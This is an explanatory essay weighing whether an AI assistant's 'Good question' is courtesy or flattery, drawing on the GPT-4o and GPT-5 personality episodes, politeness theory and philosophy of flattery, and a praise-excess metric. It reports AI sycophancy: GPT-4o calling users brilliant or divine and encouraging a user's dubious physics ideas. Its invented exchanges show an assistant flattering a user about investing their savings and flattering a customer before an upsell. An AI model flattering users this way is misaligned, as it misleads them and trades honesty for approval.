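# "Good question" from an AI assistant: politeness or manipulative flattery?

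## The phrase and why people argue about it

On 15 August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a change to the tone of GPT-5, the AI model it had released eight days earlier. The company wrote in a social media post, quoted in *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (Gülen, 2025), that users would notice "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". It added that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm its user more than the facts or merits warrant.

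"Good question" and "Great start" are praise formulas, short stock compliments that an assistant usually places before its answer. Some people hear them as ordinary courtesy, like something a lecturer might say to a student before answering. Others hear scripted compliments that win unearned goodwill and trust. The announcement sharpened this disagreement because OpenAI presented the compliments as a deliberate addition and denied in the same sentence that they were flattery.

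OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* contain a longer version. Users had found the first GPT-5 "too reserved and professional", so OpenAI added "small acknowledgements that make interactions feel more personable", including the two stock phrases and, where relevant, a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined here as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". That definition leaves out agreement and does not establish what makes flattery excessive. One "Good question" is a very small amount of flattery, but it is still more than a question with no merit deserves.

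The complaints behind the change had begun within days of GPT-5's launch. The model replaced GPT-4o, which many people had grown used to, and users called its behaviour "corporate", according to Mezha's *OpenAI will change the "personality" of GPT-5 after user criticism*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) also reports complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter limits on use. By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers, which Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, attributed to the backlash over GPT-5's colder persona. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised a personality warmer than the current one "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

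It is hard to tell from complaints how many people wanted the old warmth back. Surge AI, a firm that supplies human ratings to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on matters such as life advice and venting, and compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent; the rest were ties. The margin is thin, though the firm calls it a clear preference. If the evaluators had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight. They also marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent for GPT-5. One evaluator found it "not needed" when GPT-4o said that just thinking about a step showed bravery. Another felt that GPT-4o had answered like a friend.

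### The update OpenAI withdrew in April

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the chatbot was sucking up to them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. Altman agreed in a post, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, that the personality was "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

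People objected to much more than a stock phrase. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one contributor wrote that the model described users as brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and called this manipulation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* quotes a person who spent a weekend during that period discussing physics with ChatGPT, which kept describing the ideas as genuinely interesting. The user understood how such models work and suspected the ideas were nonsense, but still half believed they had discovered something until a friend and a spouse intervened.

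OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly plainly how an assistant acquires its manners.

Training starts with a model that has already learned from a very large body of writing how to continue text. Engineers train it further on examples of good replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to a prompt, reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals assess whether the reply is correct or safe, while others assess whether users like it, for which the company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer.

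Suppose the model writes two correct replies to the same question, "Canberra" and "Great question! Canberra", and slightly more people press thumbs-up on the second. If the model is trained on many such ratings, the compliment will become more common, although nobody at the company chose it and no step in the process checked whether the questions were great. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which sounds like an intention. But training can produce sycophancy without any intention if the ratings favour flattery, and studies of such ratings have found that they sometimes do.

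In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes in the April update, including a new reward signal built on the thumbs data, together weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the new version scored well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it sided with the users and released the update. This is a reason to doubt that asking whether people like "Good question" can settle the argument about it, since the users who tried the April version liked that too.

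### The reception in August

OpenAI chose the August compliments, named them in advance and presented them as an improvement, four months after apologising for a model that praised too much. Many of the replies were hostile. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes Mark Valorian, a user of X, who wanted the model to give information sparingly and wrote "I do not want it to pretend to be human". Another user, Gosucoder, thought the change served people who form attachments to AI and neglected those who use it as a tool. In BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), the reviewer had not minded the colder GPT-5 either.

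In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who builds products on the company's models complained that "Great question!" was "leaking into responses where it wasn't there before", in a version of the model that the announcement did not seem to cover. The developer acknowledged that it might be a one-off, and said that the clinical tone had really helped their work.

Admirers of GPT-4o were also unhappy. One, quoted by Search Engine Journal, dismissed the new manner as surface-level "kindness" and missed a model that they felt could read the room. So both people who wanted no warmth and people who wanted a kind of warmth that two stock words could not supply criticized the phrase. These critics cared enough to post, and their views are poor evidence of what the far larger number of people who didn't post thought. Altman thought the real solution was to let users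 set the style themselves. In December 2025 OpenAI added controls for more or less warmth and enthusiasm, and in February 2026 it retired the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

Excessive praise has continued in later models. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found it in 15.1 per cent of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its test conversations, and in 12.0 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

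### Praise, agreement and validation

People who argue about the phrase often conflate praise, agreement and emotional validation, which are three different ways an assistant can please someone. For example, a student writes that she has been stuck on a proof all evening and is sure the mistake is in line three. An assistant that replies "That is a sharp observation" praises her. If it replies "Yes, line three is wrong", it agrees with her. If it replies "It is frustrating to be stuck for so long", it offers emotional validation, accepting her feeling as understandable without saying whether she is right or has done well.

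Only praise judges the user or the user's work favourably, and Vennemeyer and colleagues define it that way. They point out that the behaviours can occur separately. "Sharp observation, but line three is fine" praises and disagrees, while a bare "Yes" agrees without praise. Each can also go wrong separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines agreement as sycophantic when a model echoes a false claim although it gives the right answer to a neutrally worded question. A compliment can be excessive even when every fact in the reply is correct. Validation is more a matter of degree, so *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades it on a scale and treats the excessive end as the problem.

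Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviors. Some measure whether a model accepts false statements. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that in other work the word means siding with the user in a personal conflict, or failing to question how the user has framed a request for advice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model's launch, describes a test in which the company gave its models a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw out a bad reply, then scored the replies for sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent rarer than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying ones. These are large improvements, but they describe GPT-5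 before the August version added the compliments. For that version, OpenAI announced only that sycophancy had not increased. It also published a single score that did not separate agreement from praise, so an outsider cannot tell whether a "Good question" in front of a correct answer would have changed the score. OpenAI's assurance may well be true, but it does not settle the dispute about the phrase.

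### What the two sides are arguing about

People who defend the phrase can point out that users asked for it, or for something like it. Many people find an assistant curt when it returns only bare facts. People constantly say "good question" to each other, often to acknowledge the question before answering, and few listeners take it as a judgment of the question's quality. On this view, the compliment is a small courtesy that the reader can skip, and comparing it with the April update wrongly equates a greeting with a delusion.

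Critics start from the fact that an assistant can produce the compliment without effort and attach it to any question. The more freely it does so, the less the compliment indicates about the question. A company also gains when users like its product. A lecturer who says "good question" may at least have been impressed by it, but it is doubtful that anything in the assistant corresponds to the words. The events in April also showed how far a system can drift when its makers reward it for being liked. Anthropic has instructed its assistant Claude not to open replies this way.

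The two sides often argue about different things, because "is it all right to say this?" contains several questions. Whether the phrase is polite depends on the customs of conversation, and whether it is deserved depends on the question the user asked. Whether it is sincere depends on what, if anything, the assistant thinks of that question, which no survey of users will settle. To call the phrase manipulative is to claim that it influences people by some means other than giving reasons. Whether it is harmful depends on its consequences, which experiments can measure. A defender who answers a charge of insincerity with "it is only good manners" has changed the subject, since people often say polite things without meaning them.

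Four invented exchanges help to keep these questions apart.

- Exchange A. A user asks for the capital of Australia. The assistant replies, "Great question! Canberra."
- Exchange B. A user asks something that exposes a gap in a textbook proof. The assistant replies, "Good question, the book skips a step here."
- Exchange C. A worried user asks about putting all their savings into one share. The assistant replies that the question shows how seriously they take their future.
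- Exchange D. A customer puts a question to a shop's assistant, which says "Great question!" and then recommends the shop's own paid plan.

The compliment in A is friendly enough but undeserved. The answer is right, and a user who ignores the first two words loses nothing. The question in B is good by any ordinary standard, and the rest of the sentence gives the reason, so the praise is deserved. That doesn't show that a machine can mean it, and someone who thinks no machine can will find B as insincere as A.

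Exchange C contains no stock phrase, and it compliments the person more than the question. The compliment is also close to validation, because it offers reassurance in response to a worry. A nervous reader could easily take it as encouragement, even though the assistant has not agreed that the purchase is wise. Such conversations are plausible. Since October 2026, even free users in the United States have been getting the option to connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, though OpenAI states that the service cannot act as an investment adviser.

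The words in D are the same as in A, but the speaker in D has something to sell and compliments the customer just before making the offer. The customer's question may have been excellent, so the praise could be objectionable even if it was deserved.

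## The case that it is ordinary politeness

Defenders of an AI assistant that replies "Great question! Canberra" can argue that "Great question" is a courtesy, like "Dear" at the start of a letter to the tax office. On this view, the phrase isn't meant as an assessment, so it doesn't matter whether the question was great. Linguists and philosophers have developed most parts of this defence, though nearly always for conversations between people.

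### Small talk and face

In a 1923 essay, the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski observed that a great deal of speech, such as remarks on the weather or questions about someone's health, transmits no thought at all. He called this "phatic communion", and hellog (2014), a blog on the history of English, reproduces his definition of it as talk that creates "ties of union" simply because people exchange words. It is now usually called phatic talk, meaning speech that serves to open or maintain contact rather than to convey information. The standard example is "How are you?", which is usually a greeting rather than a request for medical details.

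Zuckerman, in *The Phatic Communication and Communion*, distinguishes two meanings of "phatic". It can describe talk that bonds people, which was Malinowski's subject, or talk that keeps open the channel between them, such as "hello, can you hear me?" on a bad line. "Good question" could do either. But an assistant hardly needs it to keep the channel open, since the answer appears a moment later and proves that the message arrived. The case that it is politeness therefore has to rest on bonding, where it matters much more who or what the person is talking to.

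Face is the usual explanation for why a relationship might need attention when someone asks a question. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for a person's public self-image, which others can support or threaten. In 1978, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it. They divide face into negative face, the wish to be free of impositions, and positive face, the wish for other people's approval. Asking a question can threaten the asker's positive face because it admits to not knowing something, and hearing that the question rests on a mistake threatens it more. Brown and Levinson call attending to the wish for approval "positive politeness", and one of the strategies they list is exaggerating one's interest or approval. Under this standard theory, calling a question "great" can therefore be polite even when "fine" would be more accurate.

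How much politeness a remark calls for depends, on this theory, on how far it threatens somebody's face. Brown and Levinson write the threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers this kind of act to be. Telling a new employer that her figures are wrong scores high on all three. Telling someone that the capital of Australia is Canberra scores close to zero on R, and it is unclear what D and P would be when the speaker is a program. By this measure, exchange A needs no softening. But Brown and Levinson add that people also use positive politeness when nothing threatens anybody, to become closer to each other. OpenAI's "small acknowledgements" fit that description well. A critic may dislike the idea of becoming closer to a product, which is a different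 complaint from calling the acknowledgements bad manners.

### Compliments by formula

Most human compliments are scripted, as critics say "good question" is. In *The compliment formula*, Manes and Wolfson (1981) analysed 686 compliments that they and their colleagues had noted down in everyday American life. More than half followed one sentence pattern, as in "your hair looks nice", and 85 per cent followed either that pattern or one of two others, as in "I love your jacket" and "that's a nice colour". Of the compliments that relied on an adjective, two-thirds used nice, good, beautiful, pretty or great. "That's a good question" follows the third pattern, and both of the adjectives in OpenAI's announcement are among those five. Janet Holmes found much the same patterns in 484 compliment exchanges from New Zealand.

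Research on compliments may exaggerate how formulaic they are. *The Pragmatic-Discursive Structure of Chinese Compliments in Naturally Occurring Conversation* (2018) objects that much of this research relied on field notes or on asking people to produce compliments, which biases the analysis towards single utterances. A compliment looks more formulaic when it is written down without what was said before and after it.

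A remark can use stock wording and still mean something. Someone who hears "your hair looks nice" after a haircut takes it to be about the hair, and would be a little put out to learn that the speaker says it to everybody. Manes and Wolfson showed that people reuse the same words in compliments, but the politeness defence also requires that people who hear "good question" don't take it as a judgment of the question.

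Accounts of how people use "good question" give some support to the view that it is ordinary politeness. In a short note, the linguist Michael Shapiro (2013) says the phrase does three things at once: it compliments the questioner, heads off blame by warning that the speaker may have no adequate answer, and keeps the conversation going. In ruk.ca's *That's a good question, Bruce*, a blogger asked journalists why their interviewees say it. One freelancer thought it gave the speaker "about seven seconds to think of a real answer" and called it verbal punctuation. The freelancer had also heard it from people who were weary of being asked the same thing. All Ears English, which teaches English to foreign learners, recommends the phrase as a way to encourage the asker. None of these writers counted cases, so their accounts show what the phrase can do but not how often it does each thing.

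Two of these four uses don't apply to an AI assistant. It has no awkward silence to fill while it thinks, and it isn't admitting difficulty if a fluent answer follows at once. The other two uses are reassuring the asker and giving credit. Reassurance is the stronger defence because it doesn't depend on the question being good.

### The argument and its Kantian version

Put together, the defence runs as follows.

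1. "Good question" is a convention for acknowledging a question.
2. Competent hearers know this.
3. So the phrase deceives nobody about the quality of their question.
4. It makes asking a little easier and costs little.

An assistant that says "good question" therefore does nothing wrong and does a little good. The third step follows from the first two, because a sentence that nobody takes literally cannot mislead by being literally false. The fourth step is also necessary, because there would be no reason to add the phrase if it were merely harmless.

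Immanuel Kant, better known for his strict view of lying, gave the classic version of this argument. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he describes civilised people as actors who put on affection, respect and modesty without deceiving anyone, because everyone understands that none of it is heartfelt. He compares such virtue to small change that only a child would take for gold. He had made the same point a year earlier in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, writing that courtesies create a beautiful illusion of virtue that does not deceive, "since everyone knows how it must be taken" (Gregory's translation, in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*). In both works, the argument depends on this shared understanding.

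Kant also approved of polite pretence because he thought that people who act kindly for long enough tend to become kind, and that courtesy obliges others to return it. This reasoning applies poorly to an AI assistant. A user may pick up good manners from a polite assistant, but Kant was mainly interested in how pretence improves the person doing it, and repeating "Good question" does not bring an assistant closer to goodwill.

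In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also asks two questions about polite untruths, which *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) reprints. The first is whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant". Kant remarks that no one is deceived by it. The second is about an author who asks a reader "How do you like my work?" and will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author expects to hear.

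Kant doesn't say whether one may mislead the author. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, replying to a member of the public, thinks Kant would surely have said so if he had been convinced that one must not (Pogge (2011)). Ramsauer reads the case as an example of how people talk themselves out of a duty when keeping it would be uncomfortable. That reading probably fits better with the rest of Kant's discussion, which treats lying as a grave wrong against oneself.

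On either reading, the two cases differ because the author asked for an opinion and will draw conclusions from the reply, while the recipient of the letter never asked whether the writer was obedient. "Good question" at the start of an answer resembles the letter, since the user wanted the answer and not an assessment of the question. But if a user writes, "Is this a good question to ask my surgeon?", the same two words are a reply, and the convention no longer excuses them if they are false.

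### Manners as respect

Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that treating people with respect requires being polite to them as well as leaving them free to pursue their own goals, because politeness acknowledges the dignity they have regardless of what they have done or achieved. Learning manners also teaches children that people are owed something, since they learn to say "please" and "thank you" to people but not to cats or spiders.

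Calhoun (2000), in *The Virtue of Civility*, counts civility among the basic virtues of social life and notes that moral philosophers seldom list it. Love (2017) explains that, for Calhoun, being civil means displaying respect in the "common language" of one's society, so goodwill that nobody can recognize doesn't count. Karen Stohr, in *On Manners* (2012), separates the rules of etiquette from the moral principles behind them. She retells the story, probably apocryphal, of Queen Victoria breaking the rules to follow those principles when she drank from her finger bowl because her guest, the Shah of Persia, had mistaken his for a drink.

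If "good question" expresses respect, everyone should hear it, because people who ask dull questions have as much dignity as people who ask clever ones. This is a good reply to the charge that an assistant says it to anyone. In A Way with Words' *That's a Good Question*, a host of the radio programme takes nearly the same view, explaining that "to me, every question is good".

The wording of "good question" is a problem for this view. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect, which is owed to everyone, from appraisal respect, which people earn by their merits. "Please" and "thank you" express recognition, but "good question" is phrased as an appraisal, and some people hear it as one. The caller who raised the subject on A Way with Words felt that her questions were being judged, and wondered whether a question that wasn't praised was merely ordinary.

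An assistant can show respect without evaluating anyone, by answering carefully or by saying that it is glad to help. Love draws a similar conclusion about arguments. If we owe civility to people and not to their ideas, people who disagree need not compliment each other's views. Buss, Calhoun and Stohr together make a strong case for courteous assistants, but a weak one for saying "Good question."

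### Can a machine take part in the convention?

In 1969, David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that the members of a group keep to because each expects the others to keep to it and prefers to do so as long as they do, and all of them know this about each other. Driving on the left is an example. It is not obvious that an assistant belongs to any such group, since it is doubtful whether it expects or prefers anything.

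The defender can answer that the assistant need not be a member of the group that shares the convention. A recorded voice that thanks callers for holding has no expectations either, and callers understand it because people who share the convention chose the words. This seems right as an account of how hearers understand the phrase, but it means the courtesy comes from the company rather than the recording. A company can sensibly thank everyone who waits, but OpenAI cannot sensibly admire a question that nobody there has seen. The assistant, unlike the recording, has at least processed the question, but manners alone cannot establish whether it can sincerely mean the compliment.

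Politeness theory makes a related assumption, that the speaker has face to lose. Brown and Levinson include this in their definition of the model speaker, and both they and Goffman describe an exchange in which people protect each other's face partly because each depends on the other to do so. An assistant has no face to lose, but one reply is that the user does, and that the phrase is there for the user's sake. Experiments have also repeatedly found that people tend to respond socially to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a computer.

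But between people, the speaker's concern for their own face also limits praise. A lecturer who calls every foolish question great will soon look foolish, and most lecturers stop before that. An assistant talking privately to one user has no audience to embarrass it. Its maker's concern for reputation does limit praise, but only after many users have compared their experiences, which is more or less what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

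### What repetition does to the courtesy

McDonnell, a columnist for *Ophthalmology Times*, watched a medical student answer five questions after an online lecture. The student began every answer with "That is a great question!" The habit is widespread. Freakonomics Radio's *That's a Great Question!* (2015) says it is rare to hear an interview without at least one question being called "great".

"How are you?" is still polite even though people use it far more than "Good question." But they say it once per meeting, and it doesn't rate anything. An assistant that opens every reply with a compliment is closer to a colleague who keeps saying good morning to the same person all morning.

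Overuse of the phrase strengthens the third premise but defeats the fourth. If the phrase comes before every answer, it conveys nothing about the question and users learn to skip it, but then it cannot reassure them either. The defence works best when the phrase is common enough to count as a ritual but rare enough for users to notice.

That middle ground also has a drawback. Suppose that half of a user's questions are good, and that the assistant praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 questions, 45 good ones and 30 ordinary ones receive the phrase, while 5 good ones and 20 ordinary ones do not. A user who sees "Good question" can raise their estimate of the chance that the question was good from 50 per cent to 60 per cent. A user who doesn't see it should lower that estimate to 20 per cent. The absence of the compliment is therefore much more informative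 than its presence, which is what bothered the caller on A Way with Words.

Most users surely keep no such tally. The figures matter for those who discount the phrase when they are confident and listen for it when they are not, and these are the people it is supposed to help. Shapiro, who defends the phrase, says it is only "intermittently" necessary to mollify the person one is talking to. An assistant could therefore use the compliment only for users who apologise before asking or have just been corrected, which would make it much easier to defend as good manners.

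### Hearers who do not know the custom

Buss uses an example from David Hume to show that a polite gesture depends on a shared code. A Spanish host leaves his house before his guest to signal that the guest is now master of it, while in other countries the host leaves last as a sign of respect. A guest who doesn't know the custom gets no pleasure from it and may take offence.

"Good question" has the same weakness. McDonnell reports that Americans use it far more than other English speakers do. Wolfson compared the American compliments with a small sample from other speech communities and concluded that what counts as a compliment may differ greatly between societies. A listener from China asked All Ears English whether "that's a good question" means that the question is good or that it is hard, which is a reasonable thing to ask given what Shapiro and the journalists say about the phrase.

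The second premise is about "competent hearers", which could mean two things. If it means people who already know that the phrase is a ritual, the premise is true by definition and leaves open how many users it covers. If it means people who speak English well enough to use an assistant, the premise is an empirical claim, and some of these people are evidently unsure whether the phrase is a ritual. Kant's remark about small change also makes an exception for children, who use these products too.

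One fair reply is that some people will misread any polite phrase, and the mistake is normally tiny, since they only come away thinking slightly too well of a question. Another is that an assistant can adapt, since it writes in the user's language and could follow local custom. Both are good replies for exchange A, but they would be better if assistants did adapt. Using the same default in Ohio and Osaka follows the rule of etiquette but neglects the principle behind it, which in Stohr's story was to notice what the guest understood. The controls for warmth that OpenAI added in December 2025 help, but users have to change the setting themselves.

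### The four exchanges

In exchange A, the defence holds up against the charge of deception, since hardly anyone who asks for the capital of Australia will believe that the question was great. It is weaker on usefulness, because the user lost no face by asking, so the praise had none to restore. "Great question! Canberra" is an unneeded courtesy. It is faintly comic, and a reader may find it pleasant or tiresome, but it is hard to call it wrong.

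Exchange B hardly needs the defence. "Good question, the book skips a step here" is an appraisal, and the user should take it as one. A user who read it as a ritual would miss information. Pogge says that what a teacher tells a student should serve the student's development and not politeness alone. Praise that comes with its reason meets this standard, because the user learns which kind of question exposes a gap in a proof. But a user who has learned from exchanges like A to skip the phrase will skip it in B as well, and only the explanation after it will show that the compliment was meant.

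People do not routinely praise each other for taking their future seriously, so a worried user has no convention for discounting the compliment in exchange C. Brown and Levinson would still class it as positive politeness, which allows speakers to exaggerate approval. Kant, however, distinguished polite untruths from those told "in more serious matters, having to do with what is mine or yours", and asked whether someone who tells the second kind must answer for all the consequences. Somebody's life savings are a serious matter of this kind, so politeness does not excuse the assistant if the user takes the compliment as a sign that the plan is sound.

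Customers often expect charm from a shop and allow for it, as defenders of exchange D will point out. But Pogge notes that "mere politeness" does not cover a speaker who also stands to gain, as when the anxious author in Kant's example runs a foundation that awards grants. Buss, following Hume, holds that good manners exist to show that one does not care too much for oneself, and a compliment that leads straight into an offer of the shop's own paid plan shows the opposite. This objection could also apply to A, since every company with an assistant profits when users like it. But a baker's "good morning" is also good for trade, and nobody minds because the gain is remote and the greeting doesn't depend on a purchase, whereas in D the offer comes in the sentence after the compliment.

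## When praise becomes flattery

A compliment can be unnecessary without being flattery. Calling "Good question" flattery is a claim about the reason for the praise, and for Aristotle, only the reason separates a flatterer from someone who is merely too nice. Book 4 of his *Nicomachean Ethics* describes people who praise everything and oppose nothing because they think they must never cause anyone pain. Aristotle calls such a person obsequious if he only wants to be pleasant, and a flatterer if he does it for money or the things money buys.

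The good character lies between these extremes. Aristotle has no name for it but thinks it resembles friendship. People who have it like to give pleasure, but they refuse when the pleasure would be harmful or dishonourable, and they will cause a little pain now for something better later. Unlike friendship, it needs no affection, and people who have it treat both strangers and friends as is fitting. This suits an assistant better than friendship does, because we can ask that its praise be fitting without first settling whether it is fond of anybody.

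An assistant that calls every question great behaves like the obsequious person, and if the habit earns its company more money, the company profits as a flatterer would. Whether the assistant can have a flatterer's motive is a separate question. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that the historical idea of sycophancy as calculated insincerity for personal gain assumes a human agent.

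### Telling a flatterer from a friend

Motives are hard to see in people too. Around AD 100 the Greek writer Plutarch addressed an essay on the problem to Philopappus, a wealthy patron of the arts and so a likely target for flatterers. Plutarch worries most about flatterers who don't seem to flatter. He doesn't think praise gives a flatterer away, because well-timed praise is as much a part of friendship as criticism is. He adds that people take criticism better from someone who is also glad to praise them.

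Plutarch therefore looks for differences in behaviour, such as whether the companion ever displeases. A perfume and a medicine may both smell pleasant, but only the perfume is made for its smell. Similarly, a friend is agreeable or disagreeable depending on what will help, while a flatterer is always agreeable.

Another test is whether the praise depends on what a person did. Plutarch suggests asking whether the companion also praises us when we are absent, whether he praises others for the same conduct, whether he contradicts himself from one day to the next, and whether we privately regret what he admires. If a flatterer is too clever to be caught this way, Plutarch suggests proposing something absurd, or making senseless corrections to a piece of writing, to see whether he calls it excellent.

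Users can try most of this on an assistant. They can paste in their own essay and present it as a stranger's to find out what the assistant would say in their absence. Researchers similarly tell a model that the user wrote or likes a text, then measure how much warmer the feedback becomes. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, lists this among the standard methods.

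Asking whether an assistant would praise other people for the same conduct is not enough to identify flattery. An assistant that says "Great question!" to everybody seems to pass that test, but it also praises people for quite different conduct. An assistant's praise depends on what people do only if those who did nothing special don't receive it.

### Must flattery be false, excessive or self-interested?

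In *Flattery*, a modern philosophical account, Eylon and Heyd (2008) describe a typical act of flattery as excessive praise of someone's qualities or record, meant to make that person think well of the flatterer. They argue that it works only if the hearer takes it for an honest compliment, so flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions. Flattery need not be false, excessive or self-interested, though this account may suggest that it must be all three.

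Suppose an employee who wants Friday off tells his manager that her report was the best of the year. He knows this is true, but he would have said the same about the worst report. Eylon and Heyd count his compliment as flattery because someone who would praise the report whatever its quality is not a reliable source about it, so the manager learns nothing from him. They also allow that a person who knowingly pays a false compliment may only be tactful or polite, rather than flattering.

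Flattery need not be excessive either. In one of Eylon and Heyd's examples, a speaker lists a guest's degrees and awards without exaggeration, which is appropriate when introducing her at a public lecture but flattery at a private dinner. Calling that much praise excessive for a dinner would make "excessive" mean little more than "out of place". A clearer case is an applicant who thinks a professor's book is brilliant but calls it "sound" because he knows she distrusts gushing. This understates his opinion but still flatters her. Plutarch gives an example of flattery without words, in which some companions of King Mithridates, who fancied himself a doctor, let him operate on them. Eylon and Heyd would need another name for this, since they hold that flattery explicitly asserts some merit.

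Self-interest is the most disputed condition. If an aunt tells her nephew that his poems are as good as Keats's because she likes to see him happy, most English speakers would probably say that she flatters him, even if she wants nothing from him, not even thanks. Aristotle would call her obsequious instead. Eylon and Heyd use "flattery" more broadly than he does. They include both the schemer who is after a favour and the needy flatterer who seeks only attention and appreciation and partly means what he says. But the needy flatterer still wants something for himself, so their account probably excludes the aunt too.

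The employee, the applicant and the aunt all present their praise as an honest opinion, but would have given it even if the work had been poor. A workable definition of flattery is therefore praise that the speaker presents as an honest judgment but would have given whatever the merits, because of its effect on the hearer. If the speaker must also want something in return, the definition covers the employee and the applicant but not the aunt.

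This definition separates flattery from praise, encouragement and tact. Suppose a teacher is commenting on a student's uneven essay. "The third paragraph is clear" is deserved praise if the paragraph is clear and she would not have said it about a muddled one. "You've fixed last month's problem, keep going" is encouragement. She may well say it for its effect, but the student must really have improved. She is being tactful if she doesn't mention that she nearly stopped reading on page two. "You write like Orwell" is flattery if she says it to every student. Eylon and Heyd call scheming flattery the mirror image of tact, because a tactful person leaves things unsaid for the hearer's sake, while a flatterer says, for his own sake, things better left unsaid.

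Eylon and Heyd's account helps the politeness defence. On their view, politeness is a convention that nobody holds to the standard of truth, and praise fails as flattery if the hearer takes it as mere politeness. "Good question" therefore cannot flatter users who hear it as a ritual. Eylon and Heyd do discuss people who see through flattery and enjoy it anyway, and they quote George Bernard Shaw's remark, "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." But an assistant that says "Good question" to everyone doesn't single out any user as worth flattering.

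But critics can also apply the definition without settling whether a machine has motives. They can check whether an assistant praises good and bad questions alike. If it does, its compliments are as unreliable as the employee's.

Eylon and Heyd also think that people normally flatter those above them. Teachers can compliment their students, they argue, but cannot normally be said to flatter them. By this rule, most lecturers who say "good question" would not be flattering their students. The rule is harder to apply to an AI assistant, which often knows more than the user, like a teacher, but which the user can dismiss, like a servant. It also looks doubtful where students' ratings affect their lecturers' careers. Assistants are in much the same position because they are trained partly on users' ratings.

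### Measuring excess

To check whether praise follows merit, we need a standard for how much praise a contribution deserves. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts praise as sycophantic when a model flatters the user directly, but this doesn't settle how to tell flattery from a fair compliment. Vennemeyer and colleagues try to fill that gap with a measure they call SYPR, which compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants.

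The measure begins with observed praise, P. (P and W here are unrelated to the same letters in Brown and Levinson's politeness formula.) A language model checks each sentence of the reply for praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It rates the intensity of each instance between 0 and 1, with "That's correct" near 0. P is the sum of these intensities, so several mild compliments can equal one strong one.

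Next comes warranted praise, W. It depends on V, the quality of what the user contributed, and E, the quality one would expect from that user. Both run from 0 to 1. On a question with a right answer, V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gap between them gives the warrant:

Δ = V − E

W = α × σ(b + cΔ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The warrant therefore rises as people exceed expectations but levels off instead of growing forever. The constant α sets the ceiling, b sets how much praise people earn for simply meeting expectations, and c sets how steeply the warrant rises. Excess praise is whatever remains:

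excess = max(0, P − W)

The maximum makes too little praise count as zero excess rather than a negative amount. The researchers calculate the excess separately for praise of person, process and outcome, each with its own constants, and then take a weighted sum.

This example is only about praise of the outcome and uses the invented values α = 1, b = −2 and c = 4. A five-year-old and an engineer both work out that 5 + 5 = 10, and the assistant tells each "Great work!", which is given an invented intensity of 0.6.

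| | Five-year-old | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer, V | 1 | 1 |
| Expected quality, E | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Gap, Δ | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Warranted praise, W | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Observed praise, P | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.46 |

The child could have received a little more praise, while most of the engineer's praise was excessive. If the child had answered 11, the gap would be −0.10, the warrant would fall to 0.08, and the same "Great work!" would be excessive by 0.52.

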